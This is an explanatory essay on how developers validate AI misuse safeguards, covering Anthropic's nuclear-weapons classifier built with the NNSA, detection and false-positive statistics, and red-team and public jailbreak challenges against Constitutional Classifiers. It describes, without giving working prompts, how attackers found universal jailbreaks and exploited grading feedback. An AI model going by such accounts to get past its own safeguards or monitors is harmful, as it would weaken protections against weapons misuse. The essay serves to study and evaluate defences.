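# Validating AI safeguards against misuse in nuclear and other high-consequence domains

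## What is a misuse safeguard, and what does validating one mean?

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people from using an AI system to do serious harm. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, run smaller AI systems alongside them to catch what the training misses, and limit who may use the most capable versions. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, defines safeguards to cover harmful actions as well as harmful information. Including actions matters because current models can operate software, so a user may ask a model to carry out part of an attack as well as explain it. Validating a safeguard means gathering evidence that it stops the people it is meant to stop.

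The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls that the Forum's members, among them the largest AI developers, use or are researching. The Forum worries that models could make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons of mass destruction. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The Forum also worries about sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

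These domains differ technically, but they present a developer with much the same problem. Serious attempts at misuse are rare, so there is almost no record of failures to learn from, and a safeguard that has gone two years without an incident may not have faced anyone capable of defeating it. One successful attempt could kill a great many people, so developers can't measure the failure rate by waiting for failures. Most of the relevant knowledge is also dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. Vaccine researchers, toxicologists and reactor engineers need it, and a company looking for flaws in its own software runs much the same searches as an intruder would.

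FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, lists past cases of AI misuse in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They involve lone actors who planned shootings and bombings with the help of models, terrorist groups that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them in cyberattacks. None of the listed cases is a chemical, biological or nuclear attack, so the argument for safeguards in those domains rests mostly on tests of what models can do.

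### The layers, in the order a request passes through them

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, divides current practice into five kinds of work on three levels. Two change the model itself: filtering the data before the main training run, and post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how the model responds. Monitoring and access control operate once people are using the model. The fifth practice, evaluation before deployment, belongs to governance. Its results inform the decision to release a model, the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards, although evaluation does not itself stop anyone from misusing the model.

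Data filtering happens before a model receives any requests. The Frontier Model Forum groups it with unlearning, the targeted removal of knowledge from a model, as a way to limit capability, because a model cannot provide information that it never learned or that has been removed. The remaining layers restrict what users can get from a model that may well be able to answer.

A request starts with the user's account, which can determine which safeguards apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on its tests of a new model, covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers set by training). Anyone may use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Help Net Security's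 *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, organisations can apply for verification if the safeguards impede their biological research, and that Anthropic plans to widen a similar programme for cybersecurity professionals.

The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a smaller AI system that labels requests or answers as harmful or benign, so that the developer can block or review them. Developers have built classifiers for cyber, biology and questions about nuclear weapons. In practice, the order of safeguards is not always this clear. For example, Anthropic's cyber system for Fable 5.1 begins with a probe, a light check that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a conversation. The probe screens all traffic and passes whatever looks cyber-related to a separate language model, so that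 model doesn't have to read most ordinary traffic. The system then uses the outputs of both the probe and the second model to decide whether to block.

If the request gets through, the model's training may still lead it to decline. This trained refusal is the layer most users know, and it can weaken from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools), without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Both results describe only the inner layer, and what a member of the public could get from the released product also depends on the outer layers.

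An output classifier then reads the answer, which can be harmful even if the question looked innocent. A block by either classifier doesn't always lead to a refusal. On most interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests to Fable 5.1 that the classifiers flag. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 also handles most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5.

The last layers work after the fact. Human or automated reviewers look back over conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and the developer can close the accounts involved. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs biological policy there, discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described misuse attempts it had caught. Several involved researchers who tried to use its models for biology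 with potential dual-use implications. Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its defences and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. Stiefel finds this encouraging. The report is strong evidence that people attempt misuse, but it doesn't give a success rate for the safeguards, because nobody can count the attempts that reviewers missed. Closing an account also achieves little unless the check at sign-up can recognise the same person coming back.

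Developers stack these layers because each has gaps. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The benefit depends on how often the layers miss the same requests. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten and their failures are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same requests, the three together still miss one in ten. Full independence is unlikely because classifiers and the models they guard are often similar systems with similar training.

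### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model could help someone do without safeguards. A safeguard evaluation tests how well the safeguards keep users from reaching that capability. How strong the safeguards need to be depends on what the model can do. A weak classifier is enough for a model that knows nothing dangerous, but a very capable model may be unsafe even with a fairly good one.

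For a capability evaluation, testers want a pre-mitigation model, which is the same model with its safeguards removed, as a baseline. Otherwise, refusals lower the scores and make the model look less capable than it is. For several of its biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 without harmlessness training, and even that version occasionally refused. Filtering the training data is also a safeguard, but testers cannot switch it off, so any effect it has appears as a lower score in the capability evaluation.

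Developers compare the results with their own danger thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy such a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists that work on a novel weapon of this kind would otherwise require.

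Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, whose card contains more of the evidence. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Biologists who worked with the model rated its uplift, or how much using it increases a person's chance of causing harm, at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score reserved for world-leading experts.

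Given these numbers, deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold is a judgement. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has passed CB-1, and that it assigns the level conservatively. For CB-2, an outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much the public evidence depends on labour-intensive evaluations.

The threshold then governs the safeguards. For models at CB-1, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, access controls for anyone exempt from them, rewards for people who report flaws, rapid responses to newly found jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights, since a thief could run the model without any of the other safeguards. In practice, the safeguards match the levels only loosely. Opus 5.5 has the expanded biological safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although Anthropic places it below CB-2. Claude Sonnet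 5.5, another model Anthropic treats as CB-1, has the protections of the earlier Opus 5.

None of this shows that the classifiers work. A capability evaluation establishes that the model has a dangerous capability, but whether the safeguards prevent its misuse has to be tested separately, with different measures.

### Detection rates, false positives and jailbreaks

Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant that knows the recipe for the house cake and must keep it secret. The bakery adds a classifier to flag attempts to get the recipe and tests it on 200 messages, of which 100 are such attempts and 100 are ordinary questions about ovens and opening hours. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 attempts, so its detection rate, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 90 per cent (Anthropic's cards use the word "recall"). It also flags 3 of the 100 ordinary questions, so its false-positive rate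 is 3 per cent.

With those figures, most alarms are false when attempts are rare. If the assistant receives a million messages a day and ten of them are attempts to get the recipe, the classifier catches nine on average. It also flags about 30,000 legitimate messages, so well over 99 per cent of its alarms are false. The developer can make the classifier less sensitive and miss more attempts, or keep it strict and annoy customers with false alarms.

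Developers shift between reducing false positives and keeping a wider safety margin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 and accepted more false positives for now. The 85 per cent figure is the drop in blocks, so only a new measurement of the detection rate could show how many harmful requests the looser biology safeguards now let through.

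A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A narrow jailbreak works on only some forbidden questions. For example, a customer might find a wording that makes the bakery's assistant reveal the amount of butter, but not the amount of flour or the oven temperature. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on the whole class of forbidden questions, which here means every question about the recipe.

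A jailbreak's breadth matters because making a weapon takes many steps. Anthropic's chemical and biological assessments concentrate on long processes with many bottlenecks, where one leaked answer is unlikely to be enough to complete the process. The *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks and estimates the cost of finding one for each model and domain. Where testers found none, it gives a statistical lower bound on that cost, which doesn't rule out that one exists.

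Anthropic grades jailbreaks on four properties: breadth, how much capability the attacker gains, how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A critical-severity jailbreak is bad on all four. Anthropic reports no evidence of one for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, but that doesn't rule out jailbreaks that are serious on two or three of the properties.

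### Built to specification, or fit for purpose

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product matches its specification, from validation, which checks that it does the job people need it for. Validating a misuse safeguard means gathering evidence that it achieves its purpose against the people it is meant to stop. If the bakery's specification lists every ingredient of the sponge but omits the filling, the classifier can match that specification perfectly while the assistant explains the filling to anyone who asks.

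The cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 have the same problem. Their classifiers reached the top of the scale in Anthropic's coverage test, which scores them on examples from the categories its policy forbids. This is good evidence that the classifiers match the policy. The policy lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, on the grounds that attackers more often lack the source. That distinction is reasonable, but much software is open source, and attackers can read that too. The coverage test does not measure whether the policy's distinction is the right one.

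The examples in such a test are also fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker changes approach depending on how the safeguard responds. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently on every cyber capability evaluation and Opus 4.8 took over. This inference holds for a user who asks plainly, as those evaluations do. For a user who tries to get past the classifiers, the relevant evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard as an adversary would. Anthropic red-teams its cyber safeguards separately and concludes that jailbreaking them is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

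How difficult a safeguard must make misuse depends on the threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and with what skill, time and money. CB-1 implies a small group with undergraduate training, and CB-2 implies a well-resourced team. If volunteers spend an afternoon failing to get past a safeguard, the test gives some evidence about whether it would stop the small group, but very little about whether it would stop the team. Readers can't check a developer's claim that a safeguard "works" unless the developer names the adversary.

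People blocked by one model could turn to another with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and domains, with some hardened and others quick and cheap to jailbreak. Evidence about one model's safeguards therefore supports a claim about that model, but a claim about the risk to the public needs further argument. That argument can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example. Nearly all the figures above come from Anthropic's tests of its own products. Independent validation, by a body that neither built the safeguard nor gains from its approval, is scarcer.

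## What did the test of a nuclear weapons classifier show?

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into benign and concerning. It developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, and with the department's national laboratories. In a preliminary test, the classifier correctly labelled 96 per cent of a few hundred invented conversations. People with weapons expertise looked at the results, which is unusual for a misuse safeguard. However, the 96 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform on real traffic than it seems.

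### How the classifier came about

The NNSA began by testing Claude itself. In April 2024, its staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons, Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). The pilot then moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at the NNSA, said there was a "national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the agency leads some of the US government's safety testing of frontier models,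 with a focus on those risks.

Anthropic did not disclose what the red-teamers found, because the testing was sensitive. Outsiders don't know whether Claude gave dangerous help, or how much difference any such help would have made to someone trying to build a weapon, so they can't judge how strong the classifier needs to be.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators that distinguish conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose policy and safeguards teams turned it into a classifier that can identify concerning queries in real time. In its account, Anthropic describes using the classifier to flag conversations for monitoring and does not mention blocking them.

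The NNSA's list of warning signs made the project possible, but it probably also limits the classifier. Some signs may themselves be secret, because naming them would reveal what matters in a weapon. The NNSA would have had to leave those out, so Anthropic could not have deliberately trained the classifier to look for them. Only the NNSA knows whether it left out a few minor signs or some of the most important ones.

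### Why the test used invented conversations

The NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier in the obvious way, which is to have weapons experts label a sample of real conversations and compare their labels with the classifier's. The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

They used synthetic data instead, or examples made up for the purpose. Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the labels the prompts should have received. Anthropic then refined its approach in response to the agency's comments and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

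Synthetic prompts would have been useful even without the secrecy. If one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a random sample of 300 real conversations will almost certainly contain none, and without any, a test can't measure a detection rate. Writing synthetic ones is an easy way to get enough.

However, invented prompts may be easier to label than real ones. Anthropic says its synthetic data provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Prompts generated from the same examples are also likely to resemble each other. If Anthropic had written 300 variations on 20 examples, the test would mostly measure how well the classifier handles those 20 kinds of question.

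The cycle of refinement could also have inflated the score. If developers adjust a classifier until it does well on a set of prompts, it will score better on that set than on new prompts. Developers usually avoid this problem by reserving some prompts for the final measurement. Anthropic does not say whether it did this. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, it used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, but that does not establish whether it reserved any for the final test.

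### What the three percentages imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries with no false positives, and that 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Every error was therefore a concerning item that the classifier labelled benign. Axios first reported the errors the other way round, then corrected its article to explain that the remaining 5.2 per cent were harmful conversations the classifier had missed.

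The remaining percentages and counts in this discussion are calculated from the published figures, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has reported them. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts and made no other errors, so its overall error rate of 3.8 per cent equals 5.2 per cent times the share of prompts that were concerning. That share is 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73 per cent. A set of 300 would contain about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones.

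This mix strongly affects the headline accuracy figure. With the same detection rate and no false positives, a set split evenly between concerning and benign prompts would have given an accuracy of 97.4 per cent. Accuracy is almost meaningless on real traffic, where nearly everything is benign. If one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.999 per cent of the time. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are more useful measures, but both come from small samples.

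The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the 219 concerning prompts, but it would probably have caught a slightly different share if Anthropic had generated a different set of the same kind. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 per cent of repeated tests. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically differs from the true rate by chance, is the square root of 0.948 × 0.052 / 219, or about 1.5 percentage points. The interval extends roughly two standard errors either way and, with a small correction for rates close to 100 per cent, runs from about 91 to 97 per cent. The classifier might therefore miss anywhere from one concerning prompt in 33 to one in 11.

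The formula for the standard error fails when a test finds no errors, because it then gives an uncertainty of zero, so we need a different calculation for the false-positive rate. If the classifier wrongly flags a share r of benign prompts, the chance that it gets one right is 1 − r, and the chance that it gets n right in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. We want the largest r for which a perfect run would still happen 5 per cent of the time. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The shortcut is known as the rule of three.

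The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign conversation in 27 (about 3.7 per cent) would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving the same result. Eighty-one prompts are therefore too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that its system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The result does rule out a very crude classifier, such as one that flags every mention of uranium, provided that some of the benign prompts mentioned it.

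Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent and typical of the conversations the classifier will see, but neither assumption is safe with synthetic data. If many prompts are near copies, the test contains less information than its size implies, and the true intervals are wider. If real conversations are harder to label than synthetic ones, the true detection rate could be below 91 per cent, and adding more synthetic data would not reveal this.

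### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

A false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent is too high for a classifier that looks for something very rare in a very large number of conversations, as the example of the bakery's secret recipe showed. Anthropic has not published how many conversations the nuclear classifier screens or how many of them are concerning, so this example assumes 10 million conversations, of which 100 are concerning. At the measured detection rate, the classifier would flag about 95 of the 100. The table shows how many benign conversations it would also flag at different false-positive rates. The last column applies the rule of three in reverse to show how many benign test items the classifier would have to label without error before anyone could claim that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

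| Assumed false-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Benign test items needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 370,000 | about 1 in 3,900 | 81 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | about 1 in 106 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | about 1 in 2 | 300,000 |

Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of benign conversations, which would be an excellent result for most classifiers, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 false flags to find 95 real ones. A tired reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false flags may well dismiss a real one too. For about half the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only one benign conversation in 100,000. Establishing such a rate would take hundreds of thousands of benign prompts, and the published test had about 81.

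Developers can partly solve this problem by adding a second check after the first classifier. Suppose the second check clears 99 per cent of the 10,000 false flags and keeps all 95 real ones. Reviewers then have about 195 conversations to read, which a small team could manage. But the system's overall detection rate then also depends on the second check. If it wrongly clears a tenth of the real flags, reviewers never see nine or ten of the 95.

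### What happened on real traffic

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running it on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then applied what it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, this step correctly identified the conversations as harmless discussion of current events.

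The classifier does produce false positives, although the test found none. That is not a fault in itself, because any usable classifier will produce some, but it shows that a synthetic test can miss an ordinary kind of conversation. People argue about nuclear weapons whenever the subject is in the news, and the benign prompts evidently did not prepare the classifier for that. Anthropic has not published how many conversations the classifier flagged in error, or how often the summarisation step clears a conversation that it should have kept.

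Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier catches real attempts came from its own red-teamers. Some of them were running routine tests on Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was in use, and it flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. In one respect this is better evidence than the synthetic test, because the red-teamers did not write their prompts with the classifier in mind.

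However, Anthropic did not say how many prompts the red-teamers sent or how many the classifier missed. Catching all of 50 prompts would be fairly strong evidence that the classifier works, while catching 12 of 200 would be evidence of a serious problem, but in both cases it would be true that the classifier caught some of their prompts. The red-teamers also didn't know about the classifier, so they can't have been trying to evade it, and the test provides little evidence of how it would perform against an adversary who repeatedly tries to get past it.

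Anthropic says that real-world performance has confirmed that the classifier works effectively. Deployment can reveal false positives, because staff can review flagged conversations and see which are harmless. Missed conversations are harder to find because they are among millions of unflagged ones. Developers could estimate how many the classifier misses by planting known concerning prompts in the traffic, as the red-teamers did by accident, and counting how many it flags.

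The classifier's usefulness also depends on the share of traffic it runs on, which Anthropic did not state and Axios described as a limited amount. If it runs on a random tenth of all conversations, it can detect only about 9.5 per cent of the concerning ones, and even a perfect classifier could detect only 10 per cent. That may be acceptable for an experiment, but for a safeguard meant to stop someone from building a nuclear weapon, coverage matters at least as much as the difference between 91 and 97 per cent.

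### What the NNSA checked

According to Anthropic, the NNSA validated that "the classifier scores aligned with the expected labels" on the synthetic prompts. This check is narrow but valuable, because whether a question about nuclear physics is coursework or a step towards a weapon can depend on details that only a weapons specialist would notice. A company that labelled its own prompts could get such cases wrong without finding out. The NNSA also supplied the indicators and the sample prompts, so its knowledge went into the classifier from the start.

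For the same reason, the agency's check does not fully count as independent validation. The NNSA helped to build the classifier and compared its answers with a standard drawn largely from the agency's own list. In the previous section's terms, this is closer to verification than to validation. The check supports the claim that the classifier matches the indicators, but it leaves open whether the indicators cover the conversations that matter and whether flagging those conversations stops anyone.

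Anthropic does not report that the NNSA tried to get past the classifier. The year of red-teaming took place before the classifier existed and targeted Claude. Anthropic also does not report that the agency looked at real user conversations, measured how often the deployed system misses content it should flag, or reviewed what happens to an account after a flag. The NNSA may have done some of this in a classified setting without the public knowing. The question of what access evaluators need to check such things applies well beyond this case.

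### Is knowledge the right thing to guard?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) raises a more basic doubt than sample size. It suggests that it may be better to concentrate on testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites than on the capabilities of AI models, because it sees access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. The paper summarises the conclusions of a series of workshops that the Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held in 2025 with AI specialists and nuclear security experts. The experts considered the theft of weapons-usable material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities to be the most severe outcomes.

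The paper covers civilian materials and facilities but not weapon design, partly because studying design requires highly classified information. It therefore doesn't refute the case for Anthropic's classifier. It does make the classifier look less important against a terrorist group, which would still lack nuclear material whatever Claude told it. A government that already has reactors and trained staff may be able to produce the material, so technical knowledge could be closer to its main obstacle. Anthropic describes the NNSA's work as an assessment of nuclear proliferation risks, a term that usually refers to the spread of weapons to more states. But a state can also afford to hire specialists and run its own AI models, and a classifier on Claude can't do much about either.

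The paper also describes how AI could help a thief or saboteur without any discussion of weapons. A model could piece together scattered public information about a facility, help plan an attack on it, or write messages to deceive its staff. The Forum points out that knowledge that is harmful in isolation is harder to identify in this field than in biology or chemistry. Much of what such an attacker would ask for is ordinary information about buildings, suppliers and people. The published account of Anthropic's classifier is about weapons development, and a classifier built to detect that could work perfectly and still let these requests through.

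The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, and its members would benefit from a conclusion that gives more of the work to nuclear operators and less to AI developers. But the paper attributes much of its reasoning to nuclear security experts, and it doesn't rule out safeguards on models. It lists classifiers as one option, along with removing information from models and limiting what is publicly available. It also says there is substantial uncertainty about which measures are needed and which industry should take them.

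Anthropic bases its argument on the severity of the possible harm: nuclear conversations with AI systems are rare but high-stakes, and a system that is too permissive could inadvertently help a bad actor. This is a fair reason to build a classifier even if knowledge is only a small part of the problem, since the burden of running one is small compared with the possible harm. However, the argument doesn't show how much a classifier reduces the risk.

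Building safeguards may itself spread dangerous knowledge. In 2026 the Romanian outlet Mediafax, in *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, relayed a BBC report that Anthropic was hiring an expert on chemical weapons and explosives, who also knew about radiological weapons, or dirty bombs, to make sure that its protections were strong enough. Anthropic told the BBC that the job was similar to posts it had already created in other sensitive fields. Some experts warned that such work gives AI tools information about weapons, even if developers tell the tools not to use it. The arrangement with the NNSA limits that risk because the agency released only indicators that it considered safe to share, but as a result the classifier may not recognise the most sensitive questions.

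### After the announcement

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Forum's January 2026 paper mentions classifiers only in its list of options and does not report that any other member has adopted this one. The software may well be easy to copy, but an equally credible test would also require the NNSA's time, because only a body with that kind of expertise can judge whether the labels are right.

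The NNSA's cooperation with Anthropic came into doubt a few weeks later. After a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, but the quoted statement did not mention the classifier. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but new models and events will bring questions that the original prompts did not cover, and the company would have to label them without the agency that supplied the standard.

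## How do results change when people try to break a safeguard?

A safeguard usually does better on a fixed set of test prompts than against people trying to defeat it. The nuclear classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts in its test. That miss rate might be acceptable if each attacker made only one attempt, but someone serious about getting a weapon will try again.

### Why a fixed test overstates protection

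A fixed test contains only the attacks that its designers thought of. The same team often trains the classifier, so an attack they didn't think of is missing from the training data too. Real traffic also differs from test prompts, which is why news from the Middle East set off Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Adaptive attackers are a bigger problem because they drop the requests that the classifier catches and look for ones that it misses.

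Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts is more likely to succeed by making more of them. If a classifier misses 5.2 per cent of harmful requests and attempts are independent, it catches all n attempts with probability 0.948ⁿ. The chance of at least one miss is therefore 1 − 0.948ⁿ, which is 41 per cent for ten attempts and 93 per cent for fifty. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over fifty attempts, the developer would need a miss rate of about 0.1 per cent, roughly a fiftieth of the measured rate.

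Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. Attackers learn from each refusal, so their fiftieth attempt is more likely to succeed than their first, which makes the true risk higher than calculated. The risk can also be lower, because resending a request that the classifier already recognises achieves nothing, and a developer that watches for repeated blocks may close the account well before the fiftieth attempt. Getting one request past the classifier is also rarely enough to complete a weapon.

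Readers can't correct for these effects by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models for Cisco, which sells security products. The models ranked differently when attacked with single messages than when attacked over several turns of conversation.

### One safeguard, three tests

Anthropic has published an unusually full record of attempts to break its Constitutional Classifiers. This safeguard pairs an input classifier with an output classifier that can stop an answer while the model is writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask for.

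Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype of the design, ran an automated evaluation of an improved version, and then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025.

| | Paid programme | Automated evaluation | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | None | 339 who got past the first question |
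| Effort | More than 3,000 hours | 5,681 generated attempts | About 3,700 hours |
| What counted as success | All ten questions answered, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | An answer with at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers | Detailed answers to all eight questions from one method |
| Result | No success | Success rate fell from 86% to under 5% | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
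| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than before | Not published |
| Computing cost | High | 23.7% more than before | Not published |

The paid programme produced the most reassuring result, but it tested the least practical system. Participants could earn up to $15,000, yet none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site. A classifier that blocks enough requests will withstand almost any attacker, so the result gives little indication of how well a usable product would perform.

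The result also depended on what Anthropic counted. Nine reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report got more than five. They add that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking scheme, so some of those answers were less useful than their scores imply. The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is reasonable, particularly because the questions varied so much in difficulty. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so an attacker who needed answers only to the easier questions would have faced a much weaker safeguard.

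One report did seem to get past the safeguard on all ten questions. Anthropic traced this to a mistake in how it had deployed the classifier. That mistake let a little more of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. The researchers reasonably didn't count this against the classifier, but it could still have helped a user with a harmful purpose, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

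The automated evaluation was better than most fixed tests, since Anthropic built the 5,681 attempts with methods it had kept out of the training data. The improved version was also far more usable. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the increase in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance. But nobody in the automated evaluation was adapting their attempts to the classifiers' responses, and Anthropic had set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of the attempts in its own collection as possible.

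In Anthropic's public challenge, nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh, according to the research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could truthfully have reported that thousands of hours of attacks had failed.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. That average excludes everyone who failed. The four account for only 200 of the roughly 3,700 hours of total effort, and dividing that total by the four successes gives about 925 hours each. Fifty hours is the better guide to what a talented attacker needs, while 925 is closer to what an attacker of ordinary skill might need, although many such attackers would never succeed.

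Two conditions of the challenge favoured the attackers. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could discover only by trying to follow the instructions. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated accounts and fixed weaknesses. But few people had faced safeguards of this kind before, and Anthropic expects attackers to get better at defeating them.

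Anthropic also argues that the jailbreaks produced worse answers than an unguarded model. It awarded points for specific details, and across all eight questions the passing answers earned about 69 per cent as many points as the unguarded ones. But participants moved on as soon as they had passed, and their average scores were mostly just above the pass mark. They might well have got more detail if they had carried on. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded ones.

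### From the challenge to a working product

In May 2025 Anthropic argued that classifiers of this kind met its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which applies to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons. The large human tests in its safeguards report used earlier versions of the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that the product might be easier to break, because its classifiers were smaller and the company had aimed for fewer false positives.

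For the version it was about to release, Anthropic relied more on fixed tests. The classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions, and 98.3 per cent of the successful attacks recorded in an earlier programme. Even so, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, and other red-teamers found several jailbreaks that extracted information of concern. The answers were usually, but not always, much worse than an unguarded model's. Anthropic says it had effective fixes for all the jailbreaks.

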